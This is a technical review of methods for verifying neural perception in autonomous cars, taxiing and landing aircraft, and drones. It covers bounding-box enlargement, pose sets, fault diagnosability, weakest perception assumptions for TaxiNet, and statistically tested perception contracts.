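A detector's box often cuts off part of the object, and a planner may treat the part outside the box as free space. In *Unaligned but Safe*, Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) calculate how much a box must be enlarged to guarantee that it covers the whole object. They assume the predicted and true boxes have an intersection-over-union (shared area divided by combined area) of at least *a*.

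Let w be the width of the predicted box, g the width of the true box and s the width of the part they share. The combined area is at least the area of the true box, so the shared area is at least a times the true area. The shared part is also no taller than the true box, so its width s must be at least a·g, which means that g is at most s/a. The true box therefore extends past any side of the predicted box by at most

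g − s ≤ s/a − s = s(1 − a)/a ≤ w(1 − a)/a.

The last step holds because the shared part is no wider than the predicted box. The same argument works for height. If w is 100 pixels and a is 0.8, the margin is 100 × 0.2/0.8 = 25 pixels. The object could stick out on either side, so the software adds 25 pixels to both, and the box becomes 150 pixels wide. In general, the width grows by a factor of (2 − a)/a.

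A smaller margin would not always be enough. If the true box is 125 pixels wide and the predicted box covers its left 100 pixels, the overlap is 0.8 and the predicted box misses the 25 pixels on the right. In most other cases, the margin is larger than necessary. A predicted box of 100 by 100 pixels grows to an area of 22,500 pixels, although the true box can't be larger than 12,500.

Schuster and colleagues compared the proved factors with the enlargement a real detector needed. They ran YOLOv5s, the network used in SMIRK, on training images from the CARLA driving simulator and measured the widths of cars.

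| Minimum overlap a | Proved factor | Largest factor needed | Average factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

Most boxes needed almost no enlargement, so a factor taken from data would restrict the planner much less. But it would be easy to choose a factor that is too small. For a = 0.5, at least one car in the training images needed a factor of 2.26, while even the average plus six standard deviations is only 1.78.

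Many planners already keep a fixed distance from every obstacle, and this buffer can count towards the margin. The saving is often small. For a = 0.5, a buffer of half a metre on each side reduces the factor only from 3 to 2.87, because the calculation must cover the largest car seen, measured along its 7.43-metre diagonal. For a = 0.9, a buffer of about 0.8 metres makes enlargement unnecessary. However, if the planning team later shortens a buffer that was counted towards the margin, the boxes become too small.

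Covering the object in the image can also give a safe estimate of its distance if the road is flat, the camera is level and the box reaches the ground. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The feet of a pedestrian 26 metres away appear 1,500/26, or about 58, pixels below the horizon, and a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall takes up 69 pixels. With a = 0.8, the software extends a perfect box downwards by 17 pixels, to 75 pixels below the horizon, which corresponds to 20 metres. The calculated distance never exceeds the true one, so a misaligned box won't cause a car that is set to brake at 20 metres to brake too late. However, if the original box was perfect, the car brakes 6 metres early.

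If the detector misses an object altogether, there is no box to enlarge, the overlap is zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't apply if the overlap is 0.7 and the engineers assumed 0.8. The car can't detect this second failure, because calculating the overlap requires the true box. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss a few nearby pedestrians, and enlarging boxes wouldn't help with those misses. Schuster and colleagues leave missed objects to future work.

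### Keypoints and the set of possible poses

A bounding box gives little information about which way an object is facing. To find an object's pose (its position and orientation), many systems use a network to mark keypoints, such as the corners of a known object, and then calculate the pose that would put the keypoints where the network marked them. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, replace each marked point with a region and calculate every pose consistent with the regions.

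The network produces a heat map for each keypoint, which gives every pixel a probability of being the right location. Calibration uses 200 labelled images. Each keypoint's weighted error is the distance in pixels between its most probable location and the true one, multiplied by the peak probability, and an image's score is its largest weighted error. A high score means that the network gave a high probability to a wrong location for at least one keypoint. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 20th-largest of the 200 scores. If the threshold is 2, a keypoint with a peak probability of 0.4 gets a circle with a radius of 2/0.4 = 5 pixels, and one with a peak of 0.1 gets a radius of 20 pixels. With a probability of at least 90%, all of the true keypoints in a new image lie inside their circles. This guarantee holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that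 their order carries no information. That condition typically fails if the calibration images are frames of a single video.

The remaining steps are geometric. A pose is possible if it places every keypoint inside its circle, and each circle gives a quadratic inequality on the pose. The true pose satisfies all the inequalities exactly when the true keypoints are all in their circles, so the 90% guarantee for the circles also applies to the set of possible poses. Yang and Pavone then average sampled poses to get a single estimate and bound the largest distance from it to any possible pose. Computing this distance exactly is hard, so they solve a relaxed problem whose answer is never smaller than the true maximum.

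The tests used 1,214 photographs of eight household objects on a cluttered table. The set contained the true pose about as often as requested, in either 90% or 60% of images, usually to within five percentage points. The 200 calibration images were among the 1,214, which makes this match look slightly better than it is. Whenever the set contained the true pose, the actual error was below the calculated bound, as the theory requires.

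The bounds varied much more in size. Many were reasonably close to the actual error, especially at 60% coverage, but some rotation bounds were 180 degrees, which gives no information about orientation. Most of these came from one object, an egg box, whose labels appear inconsistent because the box looks the same from two sides. The calibration needed circles about ten times larger to cover those labels. Yang and Pavone see this as an advantage because the user gets a visible warning. That is better than a confident wrong answer, but a car would still need a sensible way to respond to a 180-degree bound.

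Speed is another obstacle. Each bound took about eight seconds on a workstation, while a car may need one every tenth of a second. A looser relaxation took 0.1 seconds, but at 90% coverage it never produced a rotation bound below 100 degrees.

### Writing the camera's geometry into the estimator

Aircraft landing allows stronger guarantees because a runway has a known shape. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) start from the equations of a pinhole camera, which give the pixel where any point on the runway appears. They rewrite these equations as a ReLU network with hand-chosen weights, so that a verifier can analyse the camera and a neural controller as one network. A ReLU network can't exactly compute the division by distance in the camera equations, so they describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. This moves the division into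 the change of coordinates, outside the network. Their camera model draws only the runway's two edge lines, in black and white.

Real images contain more than the runway, so in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023), Santa Cruz and Shoukry use the same camera model as a filter. They divide the possible aircraft states into small regions and calculate in advance which pixels the runway could occupy when seen from anywhere in each region. During the approach, for each region, the filter erases all other pixels and checks whether the remaining lines could be a runway seen from there. The regions that pass form a certified set of possible states. A separate, unverified network estimates the state. The system uses that estimate if it lies in the certified set, and otherwise uses the centre of the set.

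The replacement has a better guarantee than the network's estimate. Suppose the certified set puts the altitude between 90 and 110 metres. The centre, 100 metres, is wrong by at most 10 metres. A network estimate of 92 metres also passes, but it could be wrong by 18 metres, since the true altitude could be 110. The network is kept because it is presumably more accurate on most images, but its accuracy isn't part of the proof.

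Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, extend the idea to all six coordinates of a pose and to any flat-sided target of known shape, such as a stop sign or standard runway markings. They also divide the possible poses into boxes and precompute every pixel that the target could cover from each box. They discard the boxes whose precomputed pixels don't fit the actual image, then use the positions of the target's corners to narrow the pose further within the remaining boxes. They report tight pose sets in synthetic experiments and in real-world experiments with noisy images. The precomputation could become large, since dividing each of the six coordinates into only ten intervals gives a million boxes.

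Both landing methods give a guarantee for every image that meets their demanding assumptions, whereas Yang and Pavone's guarantee allows failure on up to one image in ten. Santa Cruz and Shoukry assume that other objects stay clear of the runway's pixels and don't look like a runway, so a parallel taxiway with two bright edges could be a problem. Ladner and colleagues allow a fixed number of wrong pixels but assume that noise never erases pixels along the target's edges. They rely on event-based cameras, which pick out edges well because they register changes in brightness, but fog or a patch of snow could still break this assumption.

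These methods also avoid learned recognition only because someone can write down what the target looks like. Engineers can do that for a stop sign, once the system knows which pixels belong to it, but not for a pedestrian. For most objects a car has to detect, they still need a network for the first step and some evidence about its errors.

### Finding the faulty module by cross-checking

A second module that measures the same thing can provide such evidence. Rahman and colleagues list several checks of this kind. A monitor can transfer a detection from the left camera's image to the right camera's and check whether the right camera's detector also found it, look for objects that vanish between frames, or compare the road area found by a camera network with road edges measured by lidar. A disagreement shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify which module is at fault.

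Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, answer that question with a theory from the 1960s about computers that test one another. They assume that a working module's checks are always correct, while a faulty module's checks can give any result. A system is t-diagnosable if the results always identify every faulty module, provided that at most t are faulty. A system of n modules has this property exactly when:

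- n is at least 2t + 1;
- at least t other modules check each module;
- for every p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules checks more than p modules outside the group.

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar module each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and software compares every pair. With three modules, t can be at most 1. If at most one module is faulty, there are four possible results:

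| Faulty module | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

All four rows differ, so the results identify the faulty module. The first two of the three comparisons are enough. With only two modules, there would be a single comparison, which could detect a fault but not locate it.

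Suppose the true distance is 30 metres and the radar reports it correctly, but the camera and lidar both report 41 metres. The results match the last row, so the system identifies the radar as faulty, although it is the only correct module. The theorem covers only one faulty module, so this example doesn't contradict it. The case still matters because heavy rain can disturb the camera and the lidar together.

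Adding modules doesn't necessarily increase the number of faults a pipeline can identify. Antonante and colleagues analysed a pipeline of 11 modules that estimates a car's own position. The first condition would allow it to identify up to five faults, but one module is checked by only two others, which lowers the limit to two. The third condition fails for t = 2 because one group of eight modules checks only one module outside the group, so the pipeline can identify just one fault.

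Comparing outputs over time adds more checks. For the three fastest modules, Antonante and colleagues linked three snapshots taken within 0.02 seconds, which raised the limit from one fault to three. But a module's faults count separately in each snapshot, so a single sensor that is wrong in all three counts as three faults and reaches the limit.

The assumption about correct checks matters even more. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applied the theory to Apollo's obstacle detection in a simulator. Eighteen checks compared the outputs of the camera, lidar, radar and fusion modules for missing obstacles, wrong positions and wrong classes. If every check fails whenever something it covers is faulty, the system can identify any five simultaneous faults. If a check may pass when everything it covers is faulty, as when two detectors miss the same pedestrian,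 the number falls to three. If a check may pass whenever at least one thing it covers is faulty, the number is zero. According to the paper, this last kind is the easiest to build.

With real checks, faults can therefore be identified only statistically, without the guarantee. The best method in the Apollo experiments estimated how reliable each check was and looked for the most probable combination of faults. It correctly classified 93.3% of possible faults as present or absent, compared with 92.4% for a simple rule that always blames the less trusted module in a disagreement. These figures look high because most possible faults are absent most of the time. The best method found only about 67% of the faults that occurred, and about 85% of those it reported were real. For deciding only whether anything was wrong, it was right in 77% of cases, while raising an alarm whenever any check failed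 was right in 89%.

### Contracts that don't fit together

Cross-checks and geometric steps both rely on a number having the same meaning in each module. But the teams on either side of an interface each write their own version of the condition that links their components, and these versions can differ.

The braking car from the earlier example needs 15 metres to stop and brakes when it estimates that the pedestrian is 20 metres away. It is safe as long as the estimate is within 2 metres of the truth. Suppose the perception team meets this contract but measures distance from the camera, which sits 2 metres behind the front bumper. The controller also receives each estimate 0.1 seconds after the camera takes the picture, when the car has moved another 1.5 metres. When the estimate is 20 metres, the bumper may be only 20 − 2 − 2 − 1.5 = 14.5 metres from the pedestrian, and the car would hit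 the pedestrian at about 10 km/h. Either mismatch alone would have been harmless, and both modules would pass tests against their own contracts.

The differences are easy to correct once someone notices them. If the controller subtracts 3.5 metres from every estimate, or brakes at 23.5 metres instead of 20, the car again stops at least 3 metres short of the pedestrian. A verifier can check that one team's guarantee implies the other's assumption, but only if both contracts include the reference point and the time. Zheng and colleagues argue that contracts should also specify the units, the vocabulary of object types, how modules express uncertainty and what they output when they can't determine an answer.

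A detector that returns an empty list may have found the road clear, or it may have received a black image. A planner that treats both as "no obstacles" will drive on in the second case, even though each module met its contract. Zheng and colleagues therefore want components to report "unknown" explicitly. Modules can also disagree on types. If one classes a person on a scooter as a pedestrian and another as a cyclist, a check for wrong classes fails although both detected the person correctly.

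Timing affects cross-checks in the same way. The Apollo monitor pairs the outputs that are closest in time and counts a difference of 2.5 metres or more as a wrong position. An oncoming car closing at 30 metres per second moves 0.9 metres in 30 milliseconds, which is below the threshold. If one sensor's clock is 0.1 seconds off, the same car appears 3 metres out of place, and the monitor reports a fault in a module that measured correctly. The diagnosability theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that working modules always agree.

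## Working out what the rest of the vehicle needs from perception

In the braking example, an engineer chose the contract between perception and control by hand, requiring the estimated distance to be within 2 metres of the true distance. Hand-picked contracts are often stricter than necessary. A network that always underestimates the distance by 10 metres would violate this contract, but the car would only brake early. The car brakes when the estimate falls to 20 metres and needs 15 metres to stop, so the estimate only has to reach 20 metres before the true distance drops below 15.

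Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute such a condition automatically. They analyse the controller and the vehicle's motion without the camera or the perception network, and work out which sequences of perception outputs keep the vehicle safe. The result is the weakest assumption, meaning the least demanding condition on perception that still guarantees safety. The 2018 proposal by Păsăreanu and colleagues started from the network instead, and left open exactly how its contract relates to the safety of the whole vehicle.

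### The taxiing aircraft

The test case is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the aircraft takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels. From each picture, a network called TaxiNet computes the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres) and the heading error (its angle to that line in degrees). A controller uses both to steer left, steer right or go straight. TaxiNet has 24 layers, including five convolution layers and, just before the output, three fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. TaxiNet's developers trained and tested it in the flight simulator X-Plane, according to an early draft, *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components*. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the network's average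 errors on a set of 11,108 images were 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees.

The system has two safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because it would then be off the taxiway. It must also never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to steer back. TaxiNet's developers scaled its outputs to stay inside these limits, so no output can indicate that the aircraft has left the taxiway.

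Păsăreanu and colleagues simplify all this to a model with finitely many states. In the coarsest version, the position is "left" or "right" if the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres from the line, and "centre" otherwise. The heading is "left" or "right" beyond about 11.7 degrees, and "straight" otherwise. That gives nine true states and nine estimates. The controller steers towards the line using three commands, and gives each command for three of the nine estimates. For example, it goes straight if the estimate is "centre, straight" or "left of the line, heading right", since in the second case the aircraft is already returning to the line.

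The model of the aircraft's motion is equally coarse. A left turn from a straight heading moves the aircraft one position to the left and leaves it pointing left. A right turn then straightens it without changing its position. A second left turn instead would break the heading limit.

### Computing the weakest assumption

To illustrate the algorithm on a smaller system, suppose a vehicle has only three positions (left, centre and right) and no heading, and starts in the centre. At each step, perception reports a position. The controller moves the vehicle one position to the right if the report is "left", one position to the left if it is "right", and not at all if it is "centre". The vehicle leaves the road if it moves left from the left position or right from the right position.

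An automaton describes this system as a set of states with labelled transitions between them. The events that perception shares with the rest of the system are the true positions, which the camera films, and the reports. The algorithm has five steps.

1. It combines the controller and the vehicle with the negation of the safety property. This adds an error state, which the system enters when the vehicle leaves the road. The algorithm then hides every event that perception has no part in, here the steering commands. At this stage any report can follow any position.
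2. It propagates the error state backwards. Suppose the vehicle is on the left and the report is "right". The controller steers left and the vehicle leaves the road. Once perception has made the report, it has no way to prevent this, so the state just after the report also counts as an error. The algorithm traces errors back through hidden events and position changes but stops at reports, because perception controls those.
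3. It makes the automaton deterministic, so that each sequence of events leads to exactly one state. If a sequence could lead to several states, the algorithm merges them, and the merged state is an error if any of its members is.
4. It completes the automaton by giving every state a transition for every event. The missing transitions stand for things the controller and vehicle never do, such as jumping from left to right in one step. They lead to an extra state with no restrictions.
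5. It removes the error state and every transition into it.

The remaining automaton is the weakest assumption. It forbids only the report "right" when the vehicle is on the left and the report "left" when it is on the right. Any report is acceptable when the vehicle is in the centre.

Write M₁ for the controller and vehicle, M₂ for any camera and perception network, P for the safety property and A for the computed assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that

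> M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy P if and only if M₂ satisfies A.

The "if" half guarantees safety. The "only if" half means that A never rules out a perception component that would have been safe. If a component violates A, it makes a forbidden report in a situation that the vehicle can get into, and nothing after that report prevents the error. The theorem holds only when A covers both the true positions and the reports. It is also only about models of the controller and the vehicle, so engineers must separately show that these models match the real ones.

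### What the aircraft needs from TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked the taxiing model with perfect perception and found no violations, so any violation in the model must come from wrong estimates. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and ran the algorithm to compute the assumption. The table lists what the resulting automaton permits in each true state the aircraft can reach.

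| True position and heading | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 |
| Centre, heading left | Right or straight | 6 |
| Centre, heading right | Left or straight | 6 |
| Left, straight | Right or straight | 6 |
| Left, heading left | Right | 3 |
| Right, straight | Left or straight | 6 |
| Right, heading right | Left | 3 |

Each row is a requirement that testers can check on single labelled images. For an image taken from an aircraft 5 metres to the right of the line and pointing 20 degrees to the right, TaxiNet passes if it outputs "right, heading right", "right, straight" or "centre, heading right", because the controller turns left in all three cases. An ordinary accuracy test would accept only the first output.

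A network that meets all these local requirements also meets the weakest assumption. In other systems the reverse may not be true, because the same true state can occur at several points in the automaton, each with its own acceptable estimates. One picture doesn't show which point the system has reached, so to meet the local requirements, the network's estimate must be acceptable at all of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training networks to meet these looser requirements instead of estimating exact positions, though they have not tried it. Their industrial partner uses the requirements to help decide what to demand of the network.

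They also computed assumptions for finer divisions of the taxiway, this time covering only the estimates and not the true states. With three position intervals, the assumption has 7 states and takes 0.08 seconds to compute on a laptop. With 31 intervals it has 91 states and takes 0.4 seconds, and with 101 intervals it has 301 states and takes 82 seconds. The model of the controller and aircraft is much larger, with 92,709 states in the finest version, even though that version still divides heading into only three intervals and leaves out speeds and other traffic. Each additional variable would multiply the number of states, and they call this the method's main scaling problem.

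### A monitor that has only the estimates

The assume-guarantee argument still lacks its second half, a proof that the real camera and TaxiNet meet the assumption. For the last row of the table, someone would have to prove that TaxiNet gives one of three answers for every picture the camera could take from there, including those with skid marks, poor light or bad weather. Proofs about generated taxiing images cover only what the generator can produce, so they don't settle this. In a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu described the formal proof as "difficult (impossible?)" and proposed a runtime monitor instead.

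This monitor follows the sequence of estimates through the automaton. If the next estimate would lead to an error, the system goes into a fail-safe state, such as handing control to the pilot, before the controller acts on that estimate. Because the monitor doesn't examine the image or the features, it can stop a dangerous error that looks ordinary in feature space, which the monitors on feature vectors could not do.

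However, the monitor has no access to the true position. If the aircraft could measure that reliably, it wouldn't need TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore recomputed the assumption over estimates alone. They prove that leaving events out never makes an assumption more permissive and can make it much stricter.

The three-position vehicle shows how much stricter a monitor must be when it has only the reports. Suppose that after each command a gust may push the vehicle one position to either side. Perfect perception still keeps the vehicle safe, because each correct report returns it to the centre before the next gust. But a monitor with only the reports must raise an alarm at the second report, whatever it is, even if the network is perfect. After a first report of "centre", the vehicle could be in any of the three positions. A second report of "left" would be disastrous if the vehicle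 is on the right, "right" would be disastrous if it is on the left, and "centre" would be disastrous if it is at either edge and the gust blows outwards.

Without gusts, the monitor loses nothing, because it can in effect calculate the vehicle's position from the known starting position and the past commands, which the reports determine. This applies to the taxiing model, where the aircraft starts on the line with a straight heading and its motion involves no chance. The sizes of the assumptions fit this explanation. Each is two less than the number of combinations of position and heading (3 × 3 − 2 = 7 and 3 × 101 − 2 = 301), and the aircraft can reach all but two of those combinations.

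The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the model of the aircraft's motion, though it needs no assumption about TaxiNet. In the model, an aircraft that points within 11.7 degrees of the line and goes straight never changes position. A network that ignored the camera and always output "centre, straight" would satisfy the assumption and never trigger the monitor. A real aircraft that points one degree away from the line at 10 metres per second drifts by about 17 centimetres per second, so it would leave the taxiway after about 46 seconds. The model is too coarse to include this drift, so a real aircraft doesn't satisfy it. Adding drift would fix that but also make the monitor stricter, as the gusts did. Păsăreanu and colleagues expect that their approach can be extended to models with continuous motion.

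They also used PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities in such models, to work out how often the monitor would stop the aircraft. They estimated TaxiNet's error rates from the 11,108 images. They confirmed with PRISM that the model with the monitor never violates either safety property. But for both versions of TaxiNet they tried, the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. With the error rates they publish for one version, the monitor would stop about 8% of runs within two estimates, 27% within five and 49% within ten.

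Most of the early alarms have the same cause. When the aircraft is pointing straight, TaxiNet wrongly reports about 30% of the time that it is pointing left. The controller then usually turns right, which puts the aircraft on the right and heading right, where only a left turn is safe. About 26% of the time, the next estimate does not lead the controller to turn left.

In the model, these are not false alarms, because the aircraft would have broken a limit at the next step. But one wrong turn in the model shifts the aircraft by a whole position interval, about 5 metres. A real aircraft would turn more gradually and could correct an error sooner, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to its behaviour. In the talk, Păsăreanu acknowledges the general problem that such a monitor keeps the system safe by preventing it from operating. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous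 Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) adds that such contracts don't quantify how safe the system is when perception breaks them.

The method also needs perception outputs that a person can interpret, such as a distance and an angle. Some robots act directly on learned feature vectors, and nobody can identify which part of such a vector means "left of the line". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing rules about sequences of these vectors, for instance that a gripper holding an object must not drop it before reaching the deposit box. The usefulness of such a rule depends on how well the features represent "holding an object". A characterizer for right bends has the same difficulty.

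### Networks small enough to prove

If the network is small and takes a few numbers as input instead of an image, engineers can prove the requirement instead of monitoring it. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, do this with a framework called Vehicle. An interactive theorem prover is software in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks every step. Such provers can handle complicated physical models but struggle to represent large trained networks, while network verifiers have the opposite strengths. Vehicle connects the two. If N is the network, ψ the requirement on it and Φ the safety property of the whole system, the proof has two parts:

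- N satisfies ψ, which a network verifier proves;
- any function f that satisfies ψ makes the whole system satisfy Φ, which a person proves in the theorem prover.

Engineers write ψ once, and Vehicle translates it into both queries for the verifier and a statement in the theorem prover. This removes one source of the mismatched contracts described earlier, because both come from the same condition. Vehicle can also use ψ to train the network.

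One example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position, s and s′, and outputs a change of velocity u. The theorem is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and each sensor reading is within 0.25 of the truth. The requirement on the network is

|u + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever s and s′ are both between −3.25 and 3.25.

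A short calculation shows why this is enough. Let p and p′ be the car's current and previous true positions, measured from the middle of the road, and let s and s′ be the corresponding sensor readings. If the velocity and the wind stayed the same, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last, to 2p − p′. With the network's correction u and a change d in the wind, it moves to 2p − p′ + u + d. Sensor errors make 2s − s′ differ from 2p − p′ by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 from the middle, which keeps the car on the road. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25, so the requirement applies again at the following step, and the same argument holds for every later step. By contrast, tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover a limited time, rarely more than a few hundred steps.

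Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. But the verified network is a controller, and the theorem assumes that the sensor is accurate to within 0.25. If a camera network supplied the position, that assumption would be the perception contract, and it would be as hard to prove as TaxiNet's. *Vehicle* (2024), an earlier paper on the framework, calls the car a toy scenario and notes that real controllers must also avoid obstacles and reach waypoints.

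The theorem provers do not check the first part of the proof. They treat the network as a function with no visible contents and accept the verifier's result as an axiom or an assumption, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the verifier and Vehicle's translation. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can check that the network file hasn't changed since the verifier ran. Some verifiers can now produce proofs that a theorem prover could check, but Vehicle does not yet use them.

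The second, more demanding example is a medical device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons and about 9,100 parameters, nearly as many as the braking head in the earlier example. Daggitt and colleagues proved in about 1,200 lines of Rocq that the drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit, no matter how many doses the device gives.

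The network is required to keep the present concentration plus the peak from the new dose within the limit. The device waits long enough between doses for the previous one to have passed its peak, so what remains from earlier doses can only fall. The new dose can add no more than its own peak. Marabou, a network verifier, proved that the trained network meets the requirement.

The requirement rules out overdoses but does not require the treatment to work. Daggitt and colleagues built the network mainly to show that the requirement could be met, and a network that gave hardly any of the drug would also meet it. The taxiing assumption has the same limitation, since an aircraft that always stays to the right of the centre line satisfies it.

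## Estimating perception errors from data

The weakest assumption for the taxiing aircraft came from the controller and the aircraft's motion alone, and nobody could prove that TaxiNet meets it. Engineers can instead run the network on camera images for which they know the true state, fit a model to the errors, and prove that the vehicle is safe when this model replaces the camera and network. The proof doesn't involve the network's layers, so the network can be any size. The approach is weakest in its assumption that errors in the data set represent errors on the road.

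Some of these models give a set of possible outputs for each true state. Others give each output a probability.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a function M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of outputs that perception may produce there. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and every permitted environment, the real output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe even if perception returns the worst value in M(x) at every step.

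If both conditions hold, the real vehicle is safe, because the correctness proof covers everything it can do. In the braking example, M(x) was the range of distances within 2 metres of the true distance. A short calculation showed correctness, but nobody had shown conformance.

The contract has to hold only in states the vehicle can reach. Those states depend in turn on perception, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Refining Perception Contracts* that a very crude over-approximation of them is enough to start with.

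A larger set is more likely to contain the real outputs but less likely to keep the vehicle safe. Researchers have therefore satisfied one of these two conditions by construction and tested the other.

### Lane keeping: a safe set first, then a count

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) hold the correctness requirement fixed. They test mainly on a simulated electric cart that drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. LaneNet, a lane detection network, finds the lane markings, and ordinary code computes the cart's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. A standard steering controller uses both numbers.

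They divide the positions within 1.2 metres of the centre and the headings within 15 degrees of straight into a grid of up to 160 cells. For each cell, linear regression on simulated images gives the average output as a function of the true values, and this average becomes the centre of the set. A network that is always 10 centimetres off therefore doesn't need a larger set. A solver then finds the distance from this centre to the nearest output that would make the controller act unsafely. The radius is just under that distance, so the set is about as large as safety allows. They also verify the sets together with the controller's C code, which can differ slightly from the formulas.

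What remains is to count how often LaneNet's output lies in the set. They used at least 300 test images per cell, covering three types of road and two lighting conditions. If a share p̂ of n independent images conforms, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true share p. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 300 images and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.062, so if 95% of the test outputs in a cell conform, the true share is at least 88.8%.

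On the finest grid, several cells scored above 90%. Smaller cells raised the scores, partly because one bad state no longer shrinks the radius for a large area. Using only images of two-lane roads also helped. The lowest scores were for a cart in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, because the safety condition required that the tracking error never increase, and a cart with no error can meet it only if perception is perfect. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the low scores in the middle disappeared. Scores stayed low in two corners of the grid, where the cart is in real danger because it is far from the centre and at a large angle.

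Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading these shares as the probability that the system is safe. They spread their images evenly over states and environments, but a real cart would not encounter these evenly. A share of 90% also leaves one frame in ten outside the proof. Astorga and colleagues (2023) later used decision trees instead of linear formulas to describe such sets.

### Landing: fit the set, then shrink the conditions

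Li and colleagues start from conformance instead. They follow the procedure from the first section, which shrinks the ODD until the safety proof succeeds. Their simulated aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes as it descends. A network marks key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The environment has two parameters, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

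The procedure is a loop:

1. Sample states and environments, fit the centre of each set by regression, and choose radii so that the sets contain a required share of the outputs.
2. Over-approximate all positions the aircraft can reach if perception returns any value in the sets.
3. If these positions always lie inside the boxes, stop with a proof. If at some moment they all lie outside, stop with a counterexample.
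4. Otherwise, split the range of starting positions, remove environments with large errors, and repeat.

They wanted 90% conformance with 99.9% confidence and a margin of one percentage point. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. After 12 refinements, they had a proof for the remaining light conditions and a contract that contained 92.4% of the sampled outputs.

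The remaining conditions have an irregular shape. Most very dim and very bright conditions dropped out, as expected, but so did a patch of nearly normal light with the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees, because glare hid the runway's key points. Perception worked well in dimmer light with the sun at the same angle. An ODD with one range for brightness and another for sun angle could not describe this shape.

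In 30 simulated landings under the permitted conditions, the aircraft always stayed inside the boxes. In 10 landings under the excluded conditions, it left them eight times. During the 30 successful landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 outputs (98.6%) lay within the contract. The safety theorem allows no violations, but there were about 410, or 14 per landing on average. One aircraft left the region computed in the proof but stayed inside the boxes. The landings probably succeeded because a brief violation seldom matters much, but the proof doesn't establish that.

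The stated confidence is also somewhat too high. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a set chosen before the samples are drawn, whereas Li and colleagues used the same samples to choose the set and to decide which environments to remove. Hsieh and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate test images.

Conformance can be lower when perception is less reliable, as in a second study, in which a drone flew through gates in a simulated laboratory. Li and colleagues set a conformance target of only 70% and reached 72.4% after 23 refinements. All 20 test flights under the permitted light and fog conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 under other conditions were unsafe.

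### From an estimate back to the true state

A contract takes the true state as its input, so a vehicle can't evaluate it while driving. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) instead train a small network that takes perception's estimate and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value and ellipsoids that are too large, since one that covered everything would always be correct but useless.

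They tested this on a real quadcopter that uses a camera to find its landing pad. It must switch off its motors within a box 10 centimetres wide around the pad's true position. The estimates were poor mainly because the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter were not synchronised. The ellipsoids failed to contain the true position in under 0.2% of test cases. The quadcopter landed safely with a controller that used the ellipsoids, but not with one that treated the estimates as exact.

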